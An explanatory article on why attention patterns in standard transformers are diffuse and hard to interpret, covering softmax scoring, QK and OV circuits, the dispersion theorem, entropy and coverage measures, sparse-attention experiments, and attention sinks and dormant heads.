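# Why attention patterns in standard transformers are spread out and hard to interpret

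## What an attention head does and what an attention pattern shows

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. That prediction usually depends on words further back, and attention carries information forward from those earlier tokens. At every token, each of the model's many attention heads gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each token it can read from. An attention pattern is the table of all these weights for one head on one text, and anyone with access to the model's internals can print it.

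Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models". They inspected some patterns from their own models, and many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the patterns of ordinary transformers as usually diffuse and therefore difficult to interpret and audit. Whether these two observations conflict depends on what a pattern records and what counts as interpreting it.

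### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The MLP works within one position of the text, while attention moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Both parts read the vector at a position and add their result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, so the vector at the position of "cat" soon holds a lot of information besides the token itself.

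The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, while the residual stream had 512. Vaswani and colleagues wanted several heads because a single head has to blend everything it reads into one average. Their formula concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes the heads look interdependent. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so it is reasonable to study one head at a time.

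### From scores to weights

At each position i, a head multiplies the residual stream x_i by three learned matrices and gets a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The usual gloss, found for instance in the textbook treatment *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), is that the query stands for the information a position needs, the key for what a position has to offer, and the value for the content that actually travels. Three formulas then give the head's output, with d as the length of the query and key vectors:

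Attention score: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Attention weight (softmax): a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Output at position i: W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

The dot product q_i · k_j is large when the query and key point in the same direction. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical unscaled score would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would make the gradient through the softmax almost zero. The output matrix W_O turns the weighted sum of values into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and the head adds that vector to the stream at position i.

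This example uses the text "The cat drank milk" and an invented head with d = 4, so √d = 2. The query at "milk" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (0, 1, 1, 1) for "The", (1, 0, 1, 1) for "cat", (2, 1, 1, 1) for "drank" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "milk". The dot products are 2, 4, 6 and 0, and dividing them by √d gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 7.39, 20.09 and 1, which add up to about 31.2. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.03. If the values, cut to two numbers each for brevity, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), their weighted sum is (1.37, 0.30), which is then multiplied by W_O.

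The same procedure at the other positions, with other invented queries, fills in the whole pattern:

| Reading from ↓ / to → | The | cat | drank | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| drank | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| milk | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Each row holds one position's attention weights, which sum to 1. The bottom row shows that at "milk" this head puts 64% of its weight on "drank" and 24% on "cat". Each column shows how much weight each position puts on one token. Columns have no fixed sum, and the one for "The" sums to 1.91 here.

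The zeros come from the causal mask. A language model is trained to predict the next token at every position, so no position can attend to later tokens. Suppose the query at "cat" is (0, 2, 0, 0). Its scores against the four keys would be 1, 0, 1 and 2, but the head replaces the last two with −∞, whose exponential is 0, so only "The" and "cat" receive any weight. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always a 1 followed by zeros.

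### Where a head attends and what it moves

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot product, so the attention score depends on a single combined matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K. The value and output matrices likewise combine into W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call the first the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what information it moves from there. In a thought experiment that separates the two, they run an attention-only model once to record all its patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

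This split causes errors in one of their one-layer models. A head that attends from "in" back to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind", and when it attends from "at" back to "keep", it can raise the probability of "bay". But the OV circuit works from the source token "keep" alone, so the head raises both continuations in both places, and the model also gives extra probability to "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

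The QK circuit alone determines the attention pattern. In the example above, the pattern shows that the head reads mostly from "drank", but the head might be moving the verb's identity, its tense, or almost nothing. If all values were zero, the head would write nothing to the residual stream and the table would look the same. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses this to make a formal objection to HeadKV and CompressKV, two existing methods that rank heads by the weight they place on relevant positions. These methods give the same rank to two heads with identical patterns and different output matrices, even if one contributes much more to the answer.

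### Thousands of patterns, and three kinds of spread

Every head in every layer produces its own pattern for every input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for Llama-3.1-70B, which makes 5,120 patterns, and 88 layers of 96 heads for Mistral Large, which makes 8,448. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each pattern has about half a million unmasked weights, so Mistral Large computes more than four billion of them. Some recent models produce fewer complete patterns. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) includes models that alternate ordinary attention with sliding-window layers, where a token can read only from recent tokens, or with linear-attention layers, which do not produce a softmax table.

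*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public browser for over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. Because there are too many heads to inspect one by one, users can sort them by precomputed measures, such as how strongly a head behaves like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

The number of attention patterns is a nuisance, but the harder problem is that attention can be distributed in three senses. First, it can be spread over token positions, when one row of a pattern divides its weight among many tokens. This is what "diffuse" normally means, and one can measure it from the pattern alone. Second, attention can be spread over heads, when several heads in a layer jointly perform one function and each pattern shows only part of it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect in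 *HeadVis* that this happens, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

Finally, heads in different layers can share a job, because later heads read what earlier heads wrote. An earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Luger and colleagues traced a case of K-composition in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". It did so because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head used that information to compute its key for "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

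Attention was highly concentrated, with a weight of 0.87 on a single token, but the pattern still could not be interpreted. The spread of attention over many positions is therefore only part of why patterns are hard to interpret, and making every row sharper would not have helped in this case.

Analysing the model in terms of features did help. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents something recognisable, such as Zambia. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. A transcoder does something similar for a computation. It learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. According to Luger and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for an attention layer, though several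 methods attempt it. The two heads in the Zambia example and the link between them form a small circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour.

### Describing, predicting, intervening

"Interpretable", like "distributed", can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a pattern is interpretable if a person can look at it and describe it. The pattern of another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 easily meets this standard. The model's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and a three-digit remainder, and Luger and colleagues saw the head attend from the remainder back to the "1". In 1776, for example, it attends from "776" to "1".

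A stricter test of a description is whether it predicts what the head does on new text. When the same researchers tried each year in turn in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The natural description was right about most years but wrong about the last thirteen, and neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had shown this cut-off.

Such tests can run automatically. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) prompts a language model with a written explanation of a head and a new document, and has it rate every earlier token from 0 to 10. The prompt's worked example is a head that attends from a vowel to itself and to previous vowels. For the sequence a, b, c, d, e, with "e" as the query, the correct ratings are 10 for "a" and "e" and 0 for the rest.

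Predicting a head's attention pattern, even perfectly, doesn't show whether the model uses the information the head moves. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of this literature, distinguishes plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other, and telling them apart requires intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers set a head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measure how much worse the model performs. The average is often safer, because a zero may put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's output with its output on a different input and measure how much the model's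 answer changes.

Interventions can also miss important heads. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a whole circuit is necessary (the behaviour suffers when researchers remove it) from whether it is sufficient (the behaviour survives when researchers corrupt everything outside it). They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

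Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, applied all three standards. They showed a language model a summary of the top 2.5% of each head's weights and had it write a short Python program, which serves as the description, to compute the head's pattern from the text alone. To test prediction, they compared each program's pattern with the real one on held-out stories, adding up the smaller of the two weights in every cell and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. This measure is fairly strict. In the example above, a program that put all of the weight of "milk" on "drank" would correctly find where most of the weight goes but score 0.47 on that row. When they chose the best program for each head from the whole library, the average scores were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. The best program was seldom the one written for that head,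 and in GPT-2 a different program fitted better for 95.8% of heads. The scores are therefore better evidence of how many heads follow some common template than of how well a language model can explain a particular head from its pattern.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' own patterns with the programs in the running models, starting with the best fits. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads, so the match between program and head clearly matters. But in TinyLlama, for roughly the first quarter of heads, inserting the program worked no better than deleting the head. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, heads that send most of their weight to the first token, whatever that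 token is, and contribute little. Programs of the "attend to the first token" kind also fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads, so some heads are easy to describe because they do almost nothing.

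## Why softmax gives every token some weight, and how far the weight spreads

The exponentials in the softmax formula are always positive, so every token a head can attend to gets a weight above zero, however poorly its key matches the query. In the "milk" row of the earlier example, even the token with the lowest score got 3% of the weight. (Computers round extremely small weights to zero, but the exact softmax value is always positive.) Every token that the causal mask doesn't exclude therefore contributes to the head's output, unless its value vector is zero. This is called dense attention.

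The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores: a_j / a_k = exp(s_j − s_k). A token that scores one point higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and a token that scores five points higher gets 148 times its weight. A head can therefore make the weight on any unwanted token very small, but a long text contains many unwanted tokens, and their small weights add up.

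### The lead one token needs

Suppose a head should read from one token among n, and the other n − 1 tokens all tie, g points below it. The favoured token's weight is then

a = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ and solving for g gives

g ≥ ln((n − 1)(1 − δ) / δ)

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that this lead is enough whenever every competitor scores at least that far below the target. When δ is small, the factor 1 − δ is close to 1, and dropping it gives ln((n − 1)/δ), which slightly overestimates the lead. To put 90% of the weight on one token (δ = 0.1), the simpler formula gives a lead of 9.2 points at n = 1,000 and 16.1 at n = 1,000,000, compared with exact values of 9.1 and 16.0.

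The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but if a head's lead stays fixed, its top weight falls quickly as the text gets longer. With a lead of 5, the top weight is 0.60 at n = 100, 0.13 at n = 1,000 and 0.015 at n = 10,000. At n = 10,000, the favoured token still gets 148 times as much weight as any other token, but the other tokens together get more than 98% of the weight.

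In real text, the other tokens' scores are rarely equal, and the highest-scoring ones take the most weight from the target. Bansal and colleagues show that if m other tokens score within Δ points of the target, the target's weight is at most 1/(1 + m e^(−Δ)). If 1,000 other tokens in a 10,000-token text score within 2 points of the target, it gets at most about 0.7% of the weight.

Bansal and colleagues tested the practical effect by planting a one-line bug in a code repository, or one error in a log of bank transactions, and showing Qwen3 models more and more of the surrounding material. Accuracy fell sharply although the error stayed the same. They attribute the drop to diluted attention, but falling accuracy alone doesn't prove this, because a longer text also contains more plausible wrong answers. Their remedy gives the explanation some further support. They trained only the query matrices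 for a few steps on the text at hand, which changes the attention scores but leaves the keys and values as they were. This raised the average results of Qwen3-4B by 12.6 and 14.1 points on subsets of two long-text benchmarks.

### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that under fairly general conditions no trained model can keep its attention sharp at every length. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between two constants, however many tokens there are. Let R be the distance between these constants, and let θ be the temperature, a positive number by which softmax divides every score before taking exponentials (ordinarily 1). A token does best when it has the highest possible score and all others have the lowest. Comparing this case with its opposite gives

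(1/n) e^(−R/θ) ≤ a_j ≤ (1/n) e^(R/θ)

Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, so every weight must go to zero as the text grows. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. The top token can still keep e^(R/θ) times the weight of the bottom one, as in the example with a fixed lead, so the weights need not become equal.

The theorem extends this to whole transformers with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and softmax attention over all tokens. Because the vocabulary is finite, the input vectors come from a bounded set. A continuous feed-forward layer maps a closed, bounded set to another such set, and an attention layer only takes weighted averages, which stay within the range of the vectors being averaged. The scores in every layer therefore stay within limits that do not depend on n, so the lemma applies. For any threshold ε, all of a head's weights fall below ε once n exceeds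 e^(R/θ)/ε.

The accompanying experiment used one attention head between small feed-forward networks. Each item in a set had a random value between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the model had to name the class of the item with the highest value. Veličković and colleagues trained the model on sets of 5 to 16 items and then tested it on larger ones. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Guessing would give 10%. The attention patterns also became closer to uniform as the sets grew.

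Dispersion is probably only one cause of this fall. The head also has to make much finer distinctions than it learned to make, because the highest two of 16 random values lie about 0.06 apart on average, while the highest two of 16,384 lie about 0.00006 apart. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with setting the temperature to zero, which would put all the weight on the top-scoring item. They expect this to reduce accuracy because the wrong item sometimes has the top score.

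Veličković and colleagues propose an adaptive temperature instead. Their method measures how spread out a row of attention weights is and lowers the temperature θ to match, using a curve fitted to examples where the right item had not received the top score. Without retraining, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The gains were statistically significant but small. The same curve did not work well when they simply inserted it into the language model Gemma 2B for algorithmic tasks written as text. Numbers in those tasks often span several tokens, so the model should not focus on a single token. When they fine-tuned the model with the adaptive temperature, it did better on nearly all of thirty tasks. They call the method ad hoc and note that the theorem still applies to it.

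Another approach multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the text length n. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) report that this is widely used, but that published growth rates range from √(log n) to (log n)². They find that the right rate depends on how many competitors lie close to the top score. If the factor grows too slowly, the top tokens remain unseparated, and if it grows too fast, the entropy of the row collapses. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives √(log n) for Gaussian scores and log n for geometric models. The factor can grow more slowly for Gaussian scores because the highest of n random draws also rises as n grows. The theorem doesn't apply when such a factor is used, because the scores no longer have a fixed bound. It also doesn't apply to replacements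 for softmax that allow exact zeros. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that some of these can keep a constant share of the weight on a few high-scoring tokens at any length.

The theorem implies very little about a trained model at its usual text length, because it describes what happens as the text grows without limit while the parameters stay fixed, and the length at which dispersion sets in depends exponentially on R. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, it ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, averaging 5.7. A head with the average spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens, while a head with the largest spread could put over 99% there. In Gemma 7B the largest spread was 32.7, enough for a head to put more than half its weight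 on one token in a text of a hundred trillion tokens.

The theorem also does not predict how dispersion in one layer affects the next. If a model had no residual connections and every token could attend to every other, one fully dispersed layer would make all token vectors identical, so every later layer would disperse too. But in ordinary language models, the residual stream and the causal mask keep the token vectors distinct, and a later layer can enlarge the differences between them.

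### Entropy and coverage

How far attention spreads in practice is therefore a question for measurement. The most common measure is attention entropy,

H = −Σ_j a_j ln a_j

which is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens share it equally. Its exponential e^H serves as an effective number of tokens, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRISP*. It equals 1 in the concentrated case and n in the uniform one. The "milk" row has an entropy of about 0.95, or 2.6 effective tokens out of 4. Another measure is coverage, the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to a chosen share. In the same row, two tokens cover 75% of the weight and three cover 90%.

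Counting the bright cells in a pattern can understate how far the weight spreads, because a few large weights need not contain most of the total (Yang and Li, 2026, *Beyond Sparse Weights*). The row with 1,000 tokens and a lead of 5 would show a single bright cell on a heat map, but covering 90% of its weight takes 886 tokens, and its effective number of tokens is about 600.

Yang and Li also analyze independent Gaussian scores. For long texts, the fraction of tokens needed to cover 90% of the weight approaches Φ(1.28 − σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, roughly the scale of an untrained head, this is 61% of all tokens, even though the number of large weights grows only with the logarithm of the length. With σ = 3, the fraction falls to about 4%, so a head can become much more concentrated by learning scores that differ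 more widely.

### Sparse and diffuse at once

Interpretability researchers such as Barez and colleagues call ordinary attention diffuse. Horbatko (2026), who proposes a new architecture in *Sessa*, uses the same word for attention in which many tokens have nearly equal scores, so each one's weight is roughly inversely proportional to their number. People who work on making models faster tend to assume the opposite, that attention is naturally sparse and a model needs only a few tokens at a time.

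Both descriptions can be true of the same row. Suppose 5 tokens hold 90% of the weight and 10,000 others share the rest equally. Covering 95% of the weight then takes 5,005 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues argue more generally that in long texts, once the coverage target exceeds the weight the prominent tokens hold, the number of background tokens needed to reach it grows in proportion to the text's length.

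The effect of such a tail on the output depends on its tokens' value vectors. If a head drops tokens holding a share p of the weight and rescales the rest to sum to 1, Yang and Li show that its output moves by at most 2pV, where V is the length of the longest value vector. The output doesn't change at all if the dropped and kept values have the same weighted average, which can't be determined from the attention pattern alone.

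The best-known evidence for sparsity comes from experiments that remove the tail of small weights and measure the model's performance. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) first examined the weights on 50 texts of 4,000 tokens each, assembled from Wikipedia snippets. At the last token, most heads in Llama-3-8B needed only a few tokens to cover 75% of the weight, though the first layer was clearly less concentrated than the others. The paper then limited each head to the k tokens with the highest scores. Keeping 1% of the scores generally preserved 95% of the performance on three sets of benchmarks, though the abstract more cautiously says just under 2% of the scores. On short questions of about 1,000 tokens, the newest models matched full attention with 10 tokens per head.

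The share needed varied enormously between tasks on RULER, a long-text benchmark:

| Task | Scores needed for 95% of full performance | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one planted fact | 0.001% | 1.93 |
| Tracking variables | 0.11% | 2.11 |
| Answering questions | 0.23% | 2.27 |
| Finding planted facts, harder variants | 0.27% | 2.33 |
| Counting words | 8.87% | 2.68 |

Counting words needs the most tokens, which makes sense because the relevant evidence is spread over the text. Tasks with higher entropy also needed more tokens, with a correlation of 0.85, but this rests on five categories and word counting strongly influences it. The results for the longest texts are also erratic. At 131,072 tokens, the average score was 75.2 with full attention, but it fell from 73.6 with 128 tokens per head to 63.6 with 512 and 58.5 with 8,192. If a head simply needs its top 1%, performance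 should not fall as the number of tokens per head rises, so the 1% figure is better taken as a rough average than a threshold.

These experiments show that models can often work without the tail, but not that the tail has little weight. The patterns also remain hard to read, because the selected tokens change with every query and head. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so even 10 tokens per head leave 10,240 attention edges to explain for each generated token.

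Averages also hide large differences between heads. Nguyen and colleagues divided the text into blocks of 128 tokens and compared several heads of Llama-3.1-8B. In one low-entropy head, the 50 blocks with the most weight held 99% of the total, and the first block of the text alone held 93%. In four high-entropy heads from different layers, the top 50 blocks held between 15% and 80%. They chose these heads as illustrations, from one model and one input, so the figures don't show how common each type is. A large weight on the first tokens often has little to do with what they mean, so the concentrated head is not necessarily more informative.

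Their method for speeding up models selects blocks differently for each type of head. In concentrated heads, it always keeps the first and last blocks, plus mainly those with above-average weight. In diffuse heads, it keeps enough blocks to cover an estimated 95% of the weight. With this selection, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.7 on the long-text benchmark InfiniteBench, against 48.6 with full attention. On RULER it scored slightly lower, 88.8 against 89.0, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to tasks that require combining evidence from many places.

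Heads also differed widely in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) reports that, on average, about 11 tokens per query held all but a small fixed share of the weight. Full attention uses only 1.75 times as many tokens, so the texts were evidently short. The most peaked heads allowed up to a 14-fold reduction, while heads in early layers were flatter.

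How concentrated attention is at one text length does not reliably predict how concentrated it will be at another. Yang and Li used the ranked scores from 4,000-token texts to predict how many tokens a model would need for the same coverage at 128,000 tokens, and the prediction was off by a factor of more than 1.5.

The length of the training texts also matters. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens and compared them on texts of equal length. Models trained on longer sequences had more near-zero attention weights. One of the thresholds for "near zero" was 0.001, which is a poor test at 8,192 tokens because even the weights in a perfectly uniform row, at about 0.00012 each, would fall below it. But attention entropy, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also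 fell as training length grew, at every evaluation length.

This is compatible with the dispersion theorem, which applies when the parameters stay fixed as the text grows. Muhtar and colleagues trained a separate model for each length, and a model trained on long texts can learn larger differences between scores. But their comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. They gave every model the same amount of computation, so those with longer sequences took fewer training steps, and the model trained at 8,192 tokens predicted text worse than the one trained at 2,048 (perplexity 16.3 against 14.5).

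## Why heads send much of their attention to the first token

Nguyen and colleagues examined a low-entropy head that put nearly all its weight on the first block of the text. Such heads are common. The token that attracts the weight, called the attention sink, is usually the first one, which in many models is a special start token placed before every text.

Heads send much of their attention to the first token mainly because each head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Before the output matrix is applied, its output can be close to zero only if the value vectors cancel out or most of the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Cancellation is unreliable because the value vectors change with the text. But if the first token has a tiny value vector, a head can attend to it whenever the text contains nothing relevant and add almost nothing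 to the residual stream.

Suppose the start token scores 10 for every query, ordinary tokens score 0, and tokens of the kind the head specialises in score 15. In a text of 1,000 tokens with none of that kind, the start token gets 96% of the weight. If its value vector has length 0.1 and all others have length 5, the weighted sum has a length of at most about 0.3. If a matching token appears, that token gets 99% of the weight, and the length rises to almost 5.

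### Discovery and size

Researchers had described the pattern in 2019 under names such as "null attention" and "no-op", according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). The current name, "attention sink", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which studied how to run models on endless text with limited memory. The obvious method is to store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping the last 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

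Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax denominator. The first tokens contribute much of it, so removing them greatly changes the weights on all the others. They also suggest that the sink forms at the beginning because the causal mask lets every later token attend to the first one, which makes it the easiest token to train as a sink. The models they tested needed several initial tokens, probably because the training texts did not all start with the same one. When they trained a small model with a dedicated token at the start of every sample, keeping only that token was enough.

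Published measurements of sinks use different measures, so they are hard to compare:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15-billion-parameter model | Average weight on the first token, all layers | 46.7% |
| Same model, layer 21 | Average weight on the first token | 83% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Average weight on the first token, layers 4 to 11 | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Share of heads with average weight above 0.8 on the first token | 46% |
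| Llama 3.1 70B | Same | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Same | 78% |

The first two figures come from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the third from *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026). The Llama figures come from Barbero and colleagues, who describe the last one in their introduction as almost 80% of the attention, although the measure counts heads.

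Sinks also occur outside ordinary language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that they form on separator tokens in BERT and on uninformative background patches in models that process images.

### Heads that are idle most of the time

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Barbero and colleagues found that the head's value vector was shortest for the start token and longest for the apostrophe. The head therefore makes a large change to the residual stream after an apostrophe and a very small one elsewhere.

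A head can also be idle on an entire kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code from GitHub but sends its attention to the first token on Wikipedia prose. They call a head dormant at tokens where it contributes very little and active where it contributes a lot.

Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer, single-head model on artificial character sequences to study how such heads arise. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but if the current one was "t", "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one before it. The trained head attended to the previous character when copying was needed and to the start token otherwise. When they removed the head's output, the model could no longer copy, but its other predictions were as good as before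 because the MLP handled them.

The model learned both rules within about 1,000 training steps, but the start token's score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long afterwards. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the two trends reinforcing each other. While the start token's value vector is small, attending to it disturbs the prediction less than attending to other tokens, so training raises its score. The more weight it receives, the more any remaining value disturbs the prediction, so training shrinks the value vector further. In a simplified version of the model, they prove that the score grows like half the logarithm of training time if the value vector is fixed and constant. They also saw the value vector shrink during the training of OLMo-7B, a full-size language model, but the evidence on logarithmic growth was inconclusive.

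### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

These observations don't show whether a model could compute the same thing without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one simple task, a model needs a sink.

Each sequence in the task begins with a start token. A randomly chosen later position holds a trigger token, and the other positions hold ordinary tokens. Each token has three entries that mark its type, and every token except the start token also has random numbers as its content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens up to and including the trigger, except the start token. At every other position it must output zero, like a dormant head.

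The first theorem shows that a model with one softmax attention layer needs an almost total sink to solve the task almost perfectly. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that any such model with worst-case error at most η must, with probability at least 1 − δ, put a weight of at least 1 − ε on the start token from every non-trigger position.

The second theorem covers models with several layers and is much weaker. It guarantees that, again with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one non-trigger position after the first attends to the start token with weight at least 1 − ε in at least one layer.

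The third theorem covers ReLU attention in place of softmax. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens read, not counting the start token, so the weights need not sum to 1. A one-layer model with this attention can solve the task exactly without any non-trigger position putting weight on the start token.

The proof of the first theorem works by contradiction:

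1. Suppose a nearly perfect model gives a substantial weight to some ordinary token from a non-trigger position. The output there must be almost zero, and the proof shows that this forces the ordinary token's value vector to be almost zero too.
2. This happens for a whole range of possible tokens, which includes two tokens that clearly differ in one of their content numbers. The model has reduced both to almost nothing.
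3. Put each of them in a three-token sequence, between the start token and the same trigger. The correct averages at the trigger differ, because the middle tokens differ.
4. The model cannot reproduce this difference. The middle token's value is almost zero, and so is the start token's, because at the first position it attends only to itself and must output zero. Only the trigger's value remains, and it can only move the output along one fixed direction. The difference between the correct answers can be chosen to point partly outside that direction, so the model must make a large error, which contradicts the assumption.

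The random content is essential here because a fixed value vector cannot cancel content that varies from one sequence to the next. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, by contrast, the mix of earlier tokens is fixed, so the start token's value can be set to cancel their average, and a strong sink is optional.

Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. In the one-layer softmax model, non-trigger positions put nearly all their attention weight on the start token. The ReLU model was about as accurate and had no sink. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no weight while others formed clear sinks, which the second theorem allows.

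The theorems cover attention layers without MLPs or residual connections, on a task that requires an output of exactly zero. A head in a real language model can produce a small unwanted output because later components can compensate for it. The proof is strong evidence that softmax creates a need for sinks, but it doesn't show that every sink in a large model exists for this reason.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

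In a deep model with a long text, repeated averaging by the attention layers can make the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful, which Barbero and colleagues call over-mixing. They argue that sinks slow this process across the network, because a head that attends to the sink mixes very little into each vector.

Their mathematical argument bounds how strongly a change in one token's input can affect another token's final vector. The bound adds up all paths through the layers from the changed token to the other, and each path contributes the product of its attention weights, with an allowance for the residual connections. Attention weight that goes to the sink is unavailable for these paths. The bound leaves out how the change affects the attention weights themselves, so it only partly accounts for sensitivity.

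Researchers changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect through the layers. Without the start token, the attention patterns were smoother and the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more.

The theory predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama figures fit the first prediction, though three models from one family are weak evidence. Barbero and colleagues tested the second by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and became much more common at longer lengths, while all the models predicted text about equally well. This may partly explain why Muhtar and colleagues found lower attention entropy in models trained on longer sequences. If the extra concentration was on the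 first token, those heads may not have become better at finding relevant words.

In one model trained with a fixed start token, removing that token at test time eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of this increase came from unfamiliar input, because the model had never seen a text without its start token. A model trained without a fixed start token formed a somewhat weaker sink on whatever token came first, and its loss was as low as the first model's with the start token present.

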